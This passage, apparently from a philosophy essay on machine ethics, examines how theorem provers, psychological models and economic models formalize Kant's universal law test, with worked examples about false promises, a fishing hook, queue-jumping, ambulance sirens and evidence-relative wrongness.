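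3. By B2, a promise that nobody believes does not cause anyone to have travel money, so Karli wills this too.
4. A false promise is a kind of promise. Karli therefore wills that her own false promise to Jan does not cause her to have travel money.
5. She also wills her maxim, so she wills that this false promise *does* cause her to have travel money.
6. A rational agent can't will both, so the maxim is impermissible.

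This is a real derivation. The premises do not mention right and wrong, and the contradiction is between Karli's plan and the world she wills, as the practical reading requires. But the collapse of trust at the second step comes entirely from B3. Sesardić listed several doubtful inferences between universal lying and universal distrust, and Olson's system includes none of them because B3 already links the two.

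### What one false promise does

B3 is much stronger than anything Kant needed. He predicted distrust in a world where everyone in need makes false promises, but under B3 a single false promise is enough.

Suppose we add to the system the fact that Peter once made a false promise to Paul. Lena, who has never met either of them, wants to borrow travel money from Jan and intends to repay it. Her maxim is to promise repayment in order to get the money.

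1. Peter made a false promise, so by B3 nobody believes any promise to repay.
2. By B2, no promise to repay causes anyone to have travel money.
3. Lena wills her maxim, so she wills that her promise causes her to have the money.
4. Lena also wills whatever follows from her maxim and the facts, so she wills that it does not.
5. Her will contradicts itself, and her maxim is impermissible.

The system now forbids sincere borrowing before anyone has asked what would happen if everybody borrowed sincerely. In Ganascia's program, Peter would have lost only his own credit.

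People do make false promises, so the system can permit Lena to borrow only if its facts leave out every false promise anyone has ever made. A designer could not fix this by adding that some other promise raised travel money, because that would contradict the conclusion that no promise can raise it, and Olson's rule applies only when the facts are consistent.

B3 also undermines the explanation of why Karli's maxim is wrong. In Olson's logic, acting on a maxim includes doing the act, so if Karli wills her maxim, she wills a world containing at least one false promise, her own. Nobody in that world believes promises (B3), so her promise doesn't get her the money (B2), but she also wills that it does. This contradiction follows without UL(M) or B1, so her maxim would be wrong in this system even if we never imagined anyone else acting on it.

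Kant wanted this verdict, but the reason for it is wrong. Karli's lie is tempting because a single lie does not destroy trust. The universal law test is supposed to rule out her lie by considering what would happen if everyone lied as she does, but B3 makes that step unnecessary.

Olson recognizes part of the problem. Citing Powers, the paper concedes that promising survives occasional defeats. The usual logical terms "every" and "some" can't express this, so the paper proposes adding terms such as "few" and "most".

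Suppose B3 were that people believe promises only if few people make false ones. Peter's lie would no longer stop Lena from borrowing, and Karli's lie would no longer defeat itself, so the universal law would matter. But B1 would then be too weak, since one other person who wants travel money adds only one false promise. The designer would need to add a premise that many people want travel money and decide how many false promises are too many. In the break-even model, that limit depended on the interest rate and on how much lenders could recover, and Olson's premises include neither.

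### Murder and refusing to help

Olson's murder proof makes better use of the universal law. Karli's maxim is to murder Jan to be hired over her and hold the job securely. The premises are that murdering a candidate achieves this only if nobody murders the murderer, and that somebody wants to be hired over Karli. Under the universal law, this rival murders Karli, so killing Jan doesn't give Karli a secure job. Without the universal law, the rival merely wants the job, and there is no contradiction.

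The premise that a murdered person can't securely hold a job is hard to dispute. Olson concedes that it is a strong assumption that a rival exists, but argues that Karli can never be completely certain that nobody else is after the job, and can be quite certain that Jan is. The proof concludes, with a similar qualification, that the rival murders Karli, "or karli cannot be certain that this will not happen".

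These are different claims, and the formula expresses only the first. Olson defends B1 in the false-promise proof in the same way. Someone else surely does want travel money, but Karli's inability to rule it out doesn't make it true. If being unable to rule something out were enough to justify a premise, a swindler could add the premise that at least one lender will believe him whatever other people do, since he can't rule that out either.

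Karli's maxim is to never help others, so that she has time for leisure. The premises are that everyone wills leisure time and that nobody can stay alive without help from someone else. The universal law is that everyone who wills leisure time helps nobody. It follows that nobody helps Karli, so she is not alive. But the logic also has a rule that only the living can will anything, so by willing her maxim she also wills that she is alive. Olson classifies this as a contradiction in the will.

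This verdict depends on everyone wanting leisure. If even one person doesn't, the universal law does not apply to her, so she is free to help Karli and everyone else. The contradiction then disappears, and refusing to help becomes permissible. In the first proof, a single person was also enough to change the outcome, because one liar destroyed all trust.

Olson also derives from this proof that Karli has a duty to help somebody *in order to have leisure time*. This odd result arises because the system defines a maxim as obligatory when the maxim with the opposite act and the same purpose is impermissible. The duty therefore keeps the purpose for which Karli had refused to help.

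### Few, factual and uncontroversial

Both designers acknowledge that their systems need outside information but think they need little of it. Singh describes the assumptions behind the lying and joking examples as few and uncontroversial, and refers to "minimal factual background" in a thesis on the same system. Olson stresses that the background knowledge is non-normative, meaning that it concerns what happens, not what anyone ought to do.

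They are right that the premises are factual. Someone with no moral views could judge whether B3 is true, but could not judge "do not make false promises" in the same way if the designer had simply entered that instead. Writing the premises down also lets readers criticize them. Philosophers have relied on the collapse of promising for two centuries without always stating their assumptions, whereas anyone who reads B3 can test it on Peter and Lena.

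The premises are few in each example, as claimed, but the total grows with the number of maxims. Olson uses seven premises for three maxims, with a separate set for each. Olson also introduces them as the facts "necessary for this case" after observing that the maxim is intuitively impermissible. That is reasonable in a demonstration of what the logic can do, but a machine facing a new maxim would not have the right answer in advance to guide its choice of facts.

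Olson's rule permits a maxim whenever the system can't derive a contradiction, so leaving a fact out matters as much as getting one wrong. If we delete B3 without replacing it, Karli is permitted to make her false promise, and restoring B3 removes that permission. The system is nonmonotonic in this respect, as Powers recommended, because a new fact can overturn an earlier verdict. Singh likewise chose a logic in which obligations can change with the context. But the rules about trust in both systems are still generalizations without exceptions, and those were the rules for which commonsense reasoning seemed most useful.

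Uncontroversial premises are also easiest to find for the examples philosophers have discussed longest. For the ambulance that always uses its siren, the designer would need a premise about whether other drivers would start to ignore sirens. The prover could show that the plan defeats itself if it had a premise that they would, but without one, Olson's rule would let the ambulance use its siren on every trip.

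## Counting who would act: models that compute the effects of universal adoption

Whether drivers would start to ignore sirens depends partly on how many ambulances would use them on every trip. Psychologists and economists have built models that calculate such effects instead of assuming them. The designer still has to specify how many people would act and what their acts do, and an error in either can reverse the verdict.

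### Universalizing a permission

Becoming a dentist is not wrong, even though there would be nothing to eat if everyone became one. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, conclude that people who ask "what if everybody did that?" mean something closer to "what if everyone *felt free* to do that?" Everyone already feels free to become a dentist, and this does no harm because few people want to.

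On this view, we universalize the permission to act rather than the act itself. The model therefore needs as an input the number of interested parties, meaning the people who would perform the act if they felt morally free to.

Olson's transformation works less well for the dentist. Suppose someone becomes a dentist to earn a living. Under Olson's universal law, everyone who wants to earn a living becomes a dentist too, and nobody is left to grow food. Kim and colleagues can avoid this if the dentist's reasons include liking the work. A permission allows for differences in taste even if the maxim doesn't mention them.

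It also changes what counts as universal false promising. In the loan market where four in five borrowers repaid, every borrower might feel free to cheat, even though only a fifth would gain by it.

### The fishing hook

Levine and colleagues tested their model on threshold problems, in which an act is harmless if a few people do it but harms everybody if many do. In their main example, 20 vacationers fish in a lake, and a new hook that catches far more fish comes on the market. Nothing bad happens if fewer than three people use it, but if more than seven do, the fish will be gone by the end of the summer. A vacationer called John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will.

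John's hook would benefit him and hurt no one. To explain why it might still be wrong, the model compares two imaginary worlds. In one, everybody feels bound not to use the hook, so nobody does. In the other, everybody feels free to use it, so all the interested parties do. The probability that a person judges John's act acceptable is

*P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β)).*

Here n is the number of interested parties and U(n) is total welfare when n people act. The parameter τ sets how strongly a difference in welfare affects the judgment, and β sets which way people lean when the two worlds are equally good. A negative β favors acceptance.

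Suppose, with invented numbers, that U is 0 for up to three users, falls steadily to −1 at seven, and stays there. Let τ be 4 and β be −2.

- With three interested parties, U(3) = 0, so the exponent is −2 and the probability of acceptance is 88 percent.
- With ten, U(10) = −1, so the exponent is 4 − 2 = 2 and the probability is 12 percent.

John does the same thing in both cases, with the same consequences. The only difference is how many other people would like to do it.

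The formula predicts what people will say about John. A machine that had to reach its own verdict could drop the curve and forbid the act whenever U(n) is lower than U(0).

Levine and colleagues compared their model with four rivals. The outcome model asks what one more user would change, given how many there are now. The pessimistic outcome model asks the same question but assumes that everyone who is interested will go ahead. The rule model asks only whether a rule forbids the act, and the norm model asks how many people think it wrong. With the same invented numbers, they predict the following rates of acceptance:

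| Model | Three interested parties | Ten interested parties |
|---|---|---|
| Universalization | 88 percent | 12 percent |
| Outcome | 88 percent | 88 percent |
| Pessimistic outcome | 73 percent | 88 percent |
| Rule | Same in both cases | Same in both cases |
| Norm | Higher | Lower, if interested people who abstain seem to disapprove |

The pessimistic model predicts more lenient judgments when more people are interested. If three others were going to use the hook, John would be the fourth and his fishing would start to damage the lake. If ten were, the fish would die out even without him. The norm model can produce the same predictions as universalization here, but it would predict the same drop in a lake that could never run out of fish.

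Other kinds of wrongdoing would distinguish the theories less clearly. A single armed robbery or a single driver on the wrong side of the road makes people worse off, so we can condemn either without imagining that everyone does the same.

### What people said about John

In one study, Levine and colleagues varied only the other vacationers' interest in the hook. Some participants read that none of the other 19 wanted it, because they had enough fish and liked a leisurely pace. Others read that all 19 wanted it but had decided against it out of concern for the lake. In the first group, 76 percent judged John's act acceptable, compared with 44 percent in the second. Results were similar for stories about mushrooms, birds, rabbits and clams.

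Unfairness is another possible explanation. In the second version, John takes advantage of his neighbors' restraint, and someone might resent that without imagining everyone using the hook. When a separate group considered why John's act was wrong, 86 percent accepted that the outcome would be bad if everyone did it, but 56 percent also accepted that the act was unfair.

A further study removed some of this difference. All the other vacationers would have liked to use the hook but kept to traditional methods on principle, without knowing that the hook could endanger the fish. When more than five users would destroy the stock, 51 percent of participants accepted John's act. When no number of users would do harm, 93 percent did. This is strong evidence against the norm model, since the other vacationers' attitudes were the same in both versions. It is weaker evidence against the charge of unfairness,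 because in the first version John still depends on the others' restraint, whatever their motive.

People also seem to know when the reasoning applies. Levine and colleagues gave 150 people, 20 of whom failed an attention check, short stories about different wrongs and asked which explanations were convincing. For threshold problems, participants endorsed "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" in 77 percent of responses and an explanation based on harm in 20 percent. For acts such as hitting someone, they endorsed the harm explanation in 90 percent. But they endorsed the "if everyone did that" explanation for these acts in 52 percent, so some people may accept it as a reason against almost anything.

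The clearest test of the formula varied both n and the threshold. Each participant judged John's act six times, with 0, 2, 7, 8, 13 or 19 other people interested. Half read that the harm began after four users and was complete at seven, and the other half read that it began after ten and was complete at thirteen. Acceptance fell most steeply around the threshold each participant had read about.

But most of the 350 people in the analysis did not change their answer. Fifty-five percent always accepted John's act, and 18 percent always rejected it. Only the remaining 27 percent showed the pattern that the model predicts, and Levine and colleagues fitted the formula only to them. The fit improved when they replaced the idealized U with estimates from a new group of participants, who thought that welfare would fall slightly even outside the danger zone. About 15 percent of that group believed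 that a single hook would make things worse, which may explain some of the people who always rejected the act.

These percentages may not hold for the general public. The researchers recruited adults through an online labor market and excluded many for failing control questions, including half of the 700 in the threshold study. They had good reason to be strict, because a participant who suspects that others will copy John is making an ordinary forecast, not universalizing. But the remaining participants were people willing to accept an artificial story as told.

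The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg held that people reach this kind of reasoning only as adults, and usually only after studying philosophy. Levine and colleagues therefore tried simpler stories on children aged 4 to 11 on Boston Common. In one, Jimmy wants to take a rock from a stone path for his collection. Either no other child wants a rock, or all of them do but have left the path alone to keep it intact. Children were more likely to say it was okay for Jimmy to take the rock when no other child wanted one, and the researchers found no sign that this changed with age.

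The effect was small. Among the 180 children who judged both versions, 143 gave the same answer twice. Of the other 37, 26 changed in the predicted direction and 11 changed in the opposite direction. The study did not vary the threshold, so it cannot show that the children were responding to collective harm rather than to what the other children had decided.

### Simulating a broken queue

Levine and colleagues told participants how many people were interested and what would happen to the fish. Outside the laboratory, people have to work this out for themselves. In *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) studied a case that requires more imagination. Participants watched eight characters in a video game line up to collect water, until one left the line and headed straight for the water. The 39 maps differed in their numbers of wells, ponds, obstacles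 and narrow entrances.

To predict how people would judge the queue-jumper, the researchers simulated a world in which everyone felt free to leave the line. At every step, each character plans the shortest route to the water and treats the others as obstacles, with a little randomness to prevent deadlock. The program runs the simulation five times for each map and compares how long everyone takes with how long they would have taken in line. Everyone can leave the line without trouble on an open map with several wells, but on a map with one narrow entrance they collide and slow one another down.

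When queue-jumping causes chaos, the chaos follows from the shape of the map and the rules of movement, not from a premise in the program. The program therefore comes much closer than the theorem provers to deriving the universalized world on its own.

The program still relies on assumptions about people. Its characters cannot anticipate one another's movements, so it probably exaggerates the collisions. But it also prevents some collisions by moving the characters in their original queue order, even though the world it models is supposed to have no queue.

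The simulation nevertheless matched people's expectations well. One group of 50 participants estimated how much better or worse off everyone would be if all felt free to leave the line, and their average answers correlated at 0.84 with the program's. Another group of 49 judged whether the queue-jumper had acted acceptably. A statistical model that included the simulated results and the actual effects of the one person's jump correlated at 0.89 with their judgments, compared with 0.84 without the simulated results. On one map the jump raised overall welfare and did little harm, but people condemned it, apparently because things would have gone badly if everyone had done the same.

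Universalization helped predict the judgments of 64 percent of individual participants. That is more than twice the share in the threshold study, though the two figures come from different tests. Kwon and colleagues also found that people's forecasts of a world without queues varied with how well the one queue-jumper they had just watched fared, even when the map was the same.

White, Bhui and colleagues, in *Moral flexibility in applying queuing norms can be explained by contractualist principles*, also found that universalization helps explain when people tolerate queue-jumping. *How do People Universalize?* examines how people could imagine the complicated world in which everyone adopts a maxim. It varies how far ahead simulated characters plan and how deeply they reason about one another's plans, and compares the results with human judgments. Outside psychology, *Cooperate or Collapse*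 (2024) adds a similar thought to the memory of language-model agents that share a resource.

### Homo moralis

Economists have used universalization to model what people choose, rather than how they judge others. In 2013 Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull introduced *homo moralis*, an agent who cares partly about what would happen if other people chose as he does. For two players in symmetrical positions, his utility is

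*u(x, y) = (1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x).*

Here x is his strategy, y is the other player's, and π is his own material payoff. The number κ (kappa), between 0 and 1, is his degree of morality. At κ = 0 he is the selfish *homo economicus* of textbooks. At κ = 1 he is what Alger and Weibull call *homo kantiensis*, who chooses whatever would be best for him if the other player did the same.

Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Each player can only cooperate or defect.

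- If the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 3. Defecting is worth 5(1 − κ) + κ, or 5 − 4κ. *Homo moralis* cooperates if κ is at least 1/2.
- If the other player defects, cooperating is worth 3κ and defecting is worth 1. He cooperates if κ is at least 1/3.

A player with κ = 0.4 would therefore cooperate with a defector and cheat a cooperator, because cheating a cooperator gains him 2, protecting himself from a defector gains him only 1, and the moral term is the same in both cases. Giving universalization partial weight can thus produce behavior that few people would call partly moral.

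*Homo moralis* does not believe that the other player will copy him. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (Fosgerau and Weibull, 2026) explicitly treats κ as a preference, not a belief. In its version for larger groups, the agent imagines that each other person independently switches to his strategy with probability κ. This preference is hard to distinguish from a belief by observation, however, because someone who wrongly thought that his choice would influence the other player's could behave in much the same way.

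A strategy in their model is a rule for when to buy a product, given its price and how much one values it. If everyone adopted the rule, only those who valued the product enough would buy it. This handles the dentist case differently, since everyone could adopt the strategy "become a dentist if you would enjoy it enough" without harm.

Suppose a product is worth 3 euros more to a consumer than its price, but does 10 euros' worth of environmental damage to a large population. In Fosgerau and Weibull's model, she buys it if 3 is more than κ times 10, so she buys at κ = 0.25 and refuses at κ = 0.5. Now suppose the price already includes a tax of 10 euros, and she learns that the government returns the revenue to consumers. If others bought as she did, they would cause 10 euros of damage per purchase and get 10 euros back, so the net cost to them would be zero. She then buys at either value of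 κ, with her morality unchanged, because the refund changes her model of the universalized world.

### How much weight people give it

Experimenters can't observe κ directly, because kindness and dislike of inequality may lead to the same choices as universalization. In *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, Van Leeuwen and Alger (2021) tried to separate these motives with 18 sequential games in which each player was equally likely to move first. They also asked participants what they expected others to do. Someone who cares only about actual results should respond to those expectations, whereas someone with κ = 1 should ignore them. In the published version, they sort the participants into two or three types, all of which give universalization some weight.

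Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2024), in *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation*, estimated κ in a setting that resembles Akerlof's used-car market. They had 453 people in Toulouse decide whether to take a gain that would leave another participant worse off. Sometimes participants knew that they were the one deciding, and at other times they chose before learning their role, knowing that they were equally likely to have either one. On average, they made 10.3 selfish choices out of 20 when they knew their role and 7.4 when they didn't.

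The model attributes this difference to κ. A participant takes a gain of G at a cost of L to the other person if

*G − κL ≥ β(G + L),*

where β is now a dislike of being ahead. For the neutrally worded choices, the estimates were κ = 0.26 and β = 0.19. In one of the choices, a person with 250 points could gain 50 at a cost of 140 to someone with 240. The dislike of being ahead counts for about 37, so on that alone the person takes the 50. The moral concern subtracts another 36 from the gain, leaving 14, and the person declines.

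When the instructions described the same choice as selling a defective good, people behaved more selfishly. The estimate of κ fell only to 0.23, a change that could be due to chance, while β fell by about half. All these estimates come from people who changed at least one answer between the two situations. They also rest on the assumption that participants who already knew their role did not think about having the other role. The true κ is higher if some did, and lower if the reminder merely made people more sympathetic.

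A higher κ does not always make people gentler. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. In the model in *Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025), only people with some spite reject positive offers. Among mildly spiteful people, those with a higher κ make more generous offers but also reject more of the offers they receive.

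According to *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022), Alger and Weibull proved that evolution leads to a κ equal to the degree to which similar individuals tend to meet. If people meet at random, evolution leads to selfishness.

### Harm without self-defeat

None of these models runs Kant's test, although several of their designers cite him. Levine and colleagues ask whether total welfare would fall, and *homo moralis* considers how well he himself would do. On the practical reading, Kant's test is whether the act would still achieve the agent's purpose. When enough people are interested in using the fishing hook, all three tests give the same result, because John wants more fish and there would be none.

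Levine and colleagues separated the answers by giving John a different job. He now runs a tour boat on the lake, and a new motor oil would increase his profits. The fishermen could also profit from it, but if too many boats use it, the fish will die. John's passengers don't come for the fish, so his profits would be just as high if everyone used the oil.

His maxim is to use the new oil to earn more from his tours. In the universalized world he uses the oil and earns more, so the maxim passes on the practical reading. It also passes on the logical reading, since people can still put oil in their engines after the fish are gone. It fails on the harm model if enough fishermen are interested, because they would lose their catch.

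Participants' judgments fit the harm model. About 71 percent accepted John's use of the oil when the fishermen had no interest in it, but only 42 percent did when the fishermen were interested. A separate group's answers confirmed that the story worked as intended. In that group, 90 percent thought John would be at least as likely to reach his goal if everyone used the oil, but only 14 percent thought people in general would be no worse off.

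This is evidence about how people judge, and it does not show that Kant was wrong. A Kantian could also use the will test to argue that John cannot rationally will the ruin of people whose help he may need. That argument would depend on John's need for help, not on the size of the fishermen's losses.

In the *homo moralis* model, John's choice depends on whose position he imagines himself in. If he assumes that he owns the tour boat, even a κ of 1 will not stop him, because his own payoff is safe. If he considers that he might have been one of the fishermen, as the participants in Toulouse had to, he also counts their losses.

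The disagreement can also go the other way. The plan to play tennis while others are in church is self-defeating, but if everyone merely felt free to play then, most churchgoers would presumably still go to church. The courts would stay empty and nobody would be worse off, so playing would be permissible under the harm model.

Kant's test also differs from a forecast of what John's example will lead to. *When Small Acts Scale* (2025) describes the test as a constraint on maxims, "not a sociological prediction", and offers a model that does make such a prediction. That model counts the expected effects of everyone who copies a practice against the person who started it. It would count little against John, since he knows that none of his neighbors will follow him. The harm model would still count all 19 of them if they wanted the hook.

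## Verdicts that depend on what the agent can rationally believe

John might think that nobody else wants the new hook when all 19 of his neighbors secretly do. Under the harm model, his fishing is then wrong if judged by the facts but excusable if judged by his beliefs. Kant's test has the same difficulty, because people can be wrong about what would happen if everyone adopted their maxim. The verdict could depend on what would really happen, what the agent believes would happen, or what the agent can rationally believe given the evidence.

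### Facts, beliefs and evidence

In *On What Matters*, Parfit distinguishes fact-relative, belief-relative and evidence-relative senses of "wrong". An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if we knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if our beliefs about those facts were true. The evidence-relative sense is defined in the same way as the belief-relative one, but with the beliefs that the available evidence gives us decisive reasons to hold in place of our actual beliefs.

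The Philosophers' Magazine essay *not knowing everything that matters* illustrates these distinctions with the example of someone who throws a baby's candy into the dirt for amusement, not knowing that it contains a deadly poison. The act saves the baby's life, so it is wrong only relative to the person's beliefs. Someone else might notice that the label reads "POISONOUS TO INFANTS", fail to draw the obvious conclusion, and kindly leave the baby its candy. Leaving the candy is wrong relative to the facts and the evidence, but not relative to the person's beliefs.

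For the universal law test, a fact-relative verdict depends on the real effects of universal adoption. A belief-relative verdict depends on the effects the agent expects or, in its rational version, on those the agent can rationally expect. All three standards can give different verdicts in a single case. Suppose a dispatcher sets the siren policy for a fleet of ambulances and wants them to arrive sooner. He thinks drivers will always make way for a siren because the law requires it. He has ignored a careful study on his desk from another city, where drivers kept making way when ambulances used sirens for every urgent call, but stopped when ambulances used them on every trip. He also has no way of knowing that drivers in his own city are less patient and would stop making way if ambulances used sirens for anything short of a threat to life.

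Whether the siren would still save time if every dispatcher adopted his plan then depends on the plan and the standard:

| Use the siren for | In fact | As he believes | As he can rationally believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats to life only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All urgent calls | No | Yes | Yes |
| Every trip | No | Yes | No |

If he uses sirens for all urgent calls, he does wrong only in the fact-relative sense. If he uses them on every trip, he also does wrong in the evidence-relative sense, though he sees nothing wrong with it. Mistakes can also make an agent too strict. A colleague might wrongly expect drivers to ignore sirens if every ambulance used them. She would then do wrong, relative to her beliefs, by using one for a heart attack.

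### The generalization principle

Kim and colleagues adopt the rational version of the belief-relative standard and write it into their formula. They start from an action plan,

*C(a) ⇒ₐ A(a).*

Here C(a) is the list of agent a's reasons and A(a) is the act. The arrow does not stand for logical implication. It means that a regards the reasons as justifying the act. The formula for testing the plan uses three operators:

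- □ₐS means that rationality requires a to believe S.
- ◇ₐS means that a can rationally believe S. This is the same as ¬□ₐ¬S, that is, rationality does not require a to deny S.
- P(S) means that it is physically possible for S to be true.

The plan is generalizable if and only if

*◇ₐP(∀x(C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a)).*

For a plan to pass, the agent a must be able to rationally believe that it is physically possible for everyone to have this plan while a's own reasons still apply and a still acts. We get the test proposition by filling in the reasons and the act in this condition. A plan that passes may still be unethical, because Kim and colleagues have two further principles, one about maximizing utility and one about respecting other people's autonomy.

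For the stolen watch, the parts are:

- C₁(a): a would like to possess an item on display in a shop.
- C₂(a): a can get away with stealing it.
- A₁(a): a will steal it.

The test proposition is

*◇ₐP(∀x(C₁(x) ∧ C₂(x) ⇒ₓ A₁(x)) ∧ C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a) ∧ A₁(a)).*

Kim and colleagues consider this false, because the thief cannot rationally believe that C₂(a) would still hold once shops had tightened their security.

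For the ambulance, C₃(a) is that an ambulance under a's control can arrive sooner by using its siren and lights, and A₂(a) is that a will direct it to use them. The test proposition is

*◇ₐP(∀x(C₃(x) ⇒ₓ A₂(x)) ∧ C₃(a) ∧ A₂(a)).*

Kim and colleagues say we would have evidence against this if most drivers would ignore sirens once every ambulance used them on every trip. But C₃(a) requires only that the ambulance arrive *sooner*. If one driver in ten still pulled over, the siren might save a few seconds, and the reason would remain true. A designer would have to specify how much time the siren must save.

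In an earlier version of the example, the verdict depends on a forecast about the city authorities, whereas in the later version it depends on one about other motorists. In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (Hooker and Kim 2018), an ambulance driver with no patient uses the siren because he is late for an appointment with his boss. Hooker and Kim point out that he would do the same if he were late to pick up his children from day care, so his real reasons are that it is important to be on time, that he will be late without the siren, and that he can get away with it. They predict that if all ambulance drivers did this, the city would monitor them and he would be caught.

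### How little it takes to pass

Let S be the part of the formula inside P. A plan fails if ◇ₐP(S) is false, which by the definition of the diamond means that □ₐ¬P(S) is true. The formula is therefore lenient, because a plan fails only if the agent is rationally required to believe that S is physically impossible, not if the evidence merely makes S doubtful.

Suppose some shop owners say they would lock up their watches, while others say locks and guards would cost more than the thefts. A careful person could believe either group. Rationality then does not require the thief to deny that he would get away with it, so his plan passes. If the formula began with □ₐ instead, his plan would pass only if rationality required him to believe that it could still work, so it would fail on the same evidence.

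This choice can change the verdict on false promises. Sesardić argues that some liars would still get their money if false promising were universal. I doubt he is right about most of them, but his view is hardly irrational. A borrower convinced by it could perhaps rationally believe that a false promise would still work, and his plan would then pass. To condemn him, Kim and colleagues would need to show that no rational person with his evidence could agree with Sesardić.

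Their standard therefore differs from Parfit's evidence-relative sense, which refers to what we have *decisive* reasons to believe. When the evidence is mixed, we have no decisive reasons either way, so Parfit's definition does not determine which belief to use. Kim and colleagues let the agent use the favorable belief.

Olson resolves doubts against the agent's maxim, whereas the generalization principle would resolve them in the agent's favor. In the murder proof, Karli's inability to rule out a rival for the job counts against her maxim.

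The other operator, P, is also lenient, since the watch thief passes if P is read literally. Kim and colleagues could answer that they mean something stricter, but their braking example rules out a stricter reading.

In that example, a pedestrian dashes in front of a car while another car follows closely behind. The driver can slam on the brake or not. Under the autonomy principle, a plan must be consistent with other people's ethical plans, which here include not getting injured. One way to show that the driver's act A(a) is consistent with another person's act A′(b) is to establish that

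*◇ₐP(A(a) ∧ A′(b)).*

Kim and colleagues conclude that braking satisfies this condition because the driver can rationally believe the car behind might stop in time, "even if this is improbable". Failing to brake does not, because the driver cannot rationally believe the pedestrian would escape. The driver must therefore brake.

This seems the right decision, but it relies on a generous reading of P. If an improbable escape is enough for the driver, an improbable failure by shops to react should be enough for the thief. He can rationally believe that such a failure is possible, so the test proposition for theft is true. McDonald's (2022) restatement of the watch example in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative* has this problem. McDonald writes that widespread theft would make stealing a watch "if not impossible, very highly unlikely", and then concludes that it would not be possible.

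One could set a minimum probability. If the car behind has a 10 percent chance of stopping and shops have a 1 percent chance of doing nothing, a minimum of 5 percent would allow the braking and rule out the theft. But the formula doesn't contain a minimum, so anyone who adds one would have to justify it.

A better repair would replace physical possibility with a counterfactual, so that the agent must be able to rationally believe that the agent's reasons *would* still apply if everyone adopted the plan. Kim and colleagues already use such a counterfactual when they ask, in plain English, whether the thief's plan would still work in a world full of thieves. The thief could then no longer rely on the mere possibility that shops would do nothing. Mixed evidence could still decide the case in his favor, because the repaired principle keeps the diamond, which requires only that he be able to hold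 the belief rationally.

### Why the agent's beliefs should matter

Hooker's main argument for relativity is that the test concerns the agent's own reasoning. In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018), Hooker treats an action as behavior that we can explain by the agent's reasons, which must be coherent but need not be good. Someone who lies for convenience endorses lying for everyone in the same position, and must rationally believe that nobody would then be deceived. The liar's reasons conflict with this assumption, which the liar is committed to making. Hooker adds that this is not a prediction that others will copy the liar.

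If this is the point of the test, a fact-relative verdict would not serve it. The dispatcher who uses sirens for all urgent calls after reading the study reasons well. The impatience of local drivers does not make his reasoning incoherent, because he could not have discovered it.

He also could not follow a fact-relative rule, because it would require him to act on information he does not have. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) make a similar point about their utility principle in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*. They ask agents to do what they can rationally believe will maximize utility, so a choice is not wrong simply because a rational belief about its consequences turns out to be false.

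However, the argument from coherence supports testing a maxim against the agent's actual beliefs at least as well as against rational ones. Suppose the watch thief is convinced, against all the evidence, that shopkeepers never respond to theft. His belief is foolish, but his plan fits everything he believes, so it is hard to see why his reasons for acting contradict one another. To condemn him, Hooker needs the further premise that reasons are coherent only if they fit the beliefs that the evidence requires. This is plausible, since we would otherwise excuse anyone capable of enough wishful thinking. But it makes failing the test partly a failure to assess evidence, which doesn't seem to be what Kant had in mind.

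Some verdicts do not depend much on the choice of standard. Hooker considers someone who lies to the authorities to protect a refugee. If everyone in this position lied, the authorities would probably stop believing them. But Hooker takes the purpose of the lie to be withholding information, which the authorities would still lack. This seems right, because people with no refugee in the house would truthfully give the same answer, so the authorities would learn nothing from it. If the purpose is to keep the refugee safe, though, the verdict again depends on a prediction, since officials who learn nothing from the answers may search every house.

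The Philosophers' Magazine essay raises a more general doubt about keeping a single sense of "wrong" and asking what would be wrong "given only" what the agent knows. According to the essay, no world consists of only those facts, and further facts can always matter. For example, a promise may not bind someone who made it under duress. The generalization principle avoids this objection because the agent reasons about a whole world, including the parts she knows little about. But the diamond then lets her fill in those parts however suits her, as long as the evidence does not rule it out.

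### Convenient ignorance

An agent who can benefit from gaps in the evidence has a motive to leave them there. The dispatcher who wants to use sirens on every trip is better off without the study, since only the study prevents him from rationally believing that drivers would keep making way. If he had avoided reading it, his plan might have passed.

Philosophers call ignorance culpable when the agent is to blame for it. The case is easy if he leaves the study unread on his desk, because the evidence is available to him and already counts toward what he can rationally believe. It is harder to say what he did wrong if he made sure the study never reached his desk.

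Testing the dispatcher's decision to avoid the evidence as a plan of its own would not rule it out. He avoids studies of driver behavior so that he can keep using the siren with a clear conscience. If every dispatcher did this, the plan would probably fail, because drivers would stop making way. But he has made sure that he lacks the evidence for that prediction, so he can rationally believe that the plan would still work. This test relies on the same incomplete information as the test of his siren policy, so the generalization principle must be supplemented by a separate duty to inquire.

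Relativity also means that two people can get different verdicts on the same plan. Suppose one driver has read the study and another, through no fault of her own, has not. Using the siren on every trip may be wrong for the first driver but permissible for the second. If the first driver tells the second about the study, her plan becomes unethical, even though conditions on the roads have not changed.

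This looks odd for a principle that Kim and colleagues derive from the universality of reason, the idea that if reasons justify an act for one agent, they justify it for anyone they apply to. They could reply that the principle treats the two drivers alike, since each would get the other's verdict if they had the other's evidence. I think this reply is right up to a point, because we do judge a doctor differently from a passer-by who gives the same bad advice.

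But the difference in verdicts affects third parties. Kim and colleagues hold that stopping someone from carrying out an unethical plan does not violate that person's autonomy, because such a plan has no coherent reasons behind it. Whether a supervisor may switch off the second driver's siren could then depend on what that driver has read. Under a fact-relative standard, the supervisor would at least have the same answer for both ambulances.

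### Kant on error and doubt

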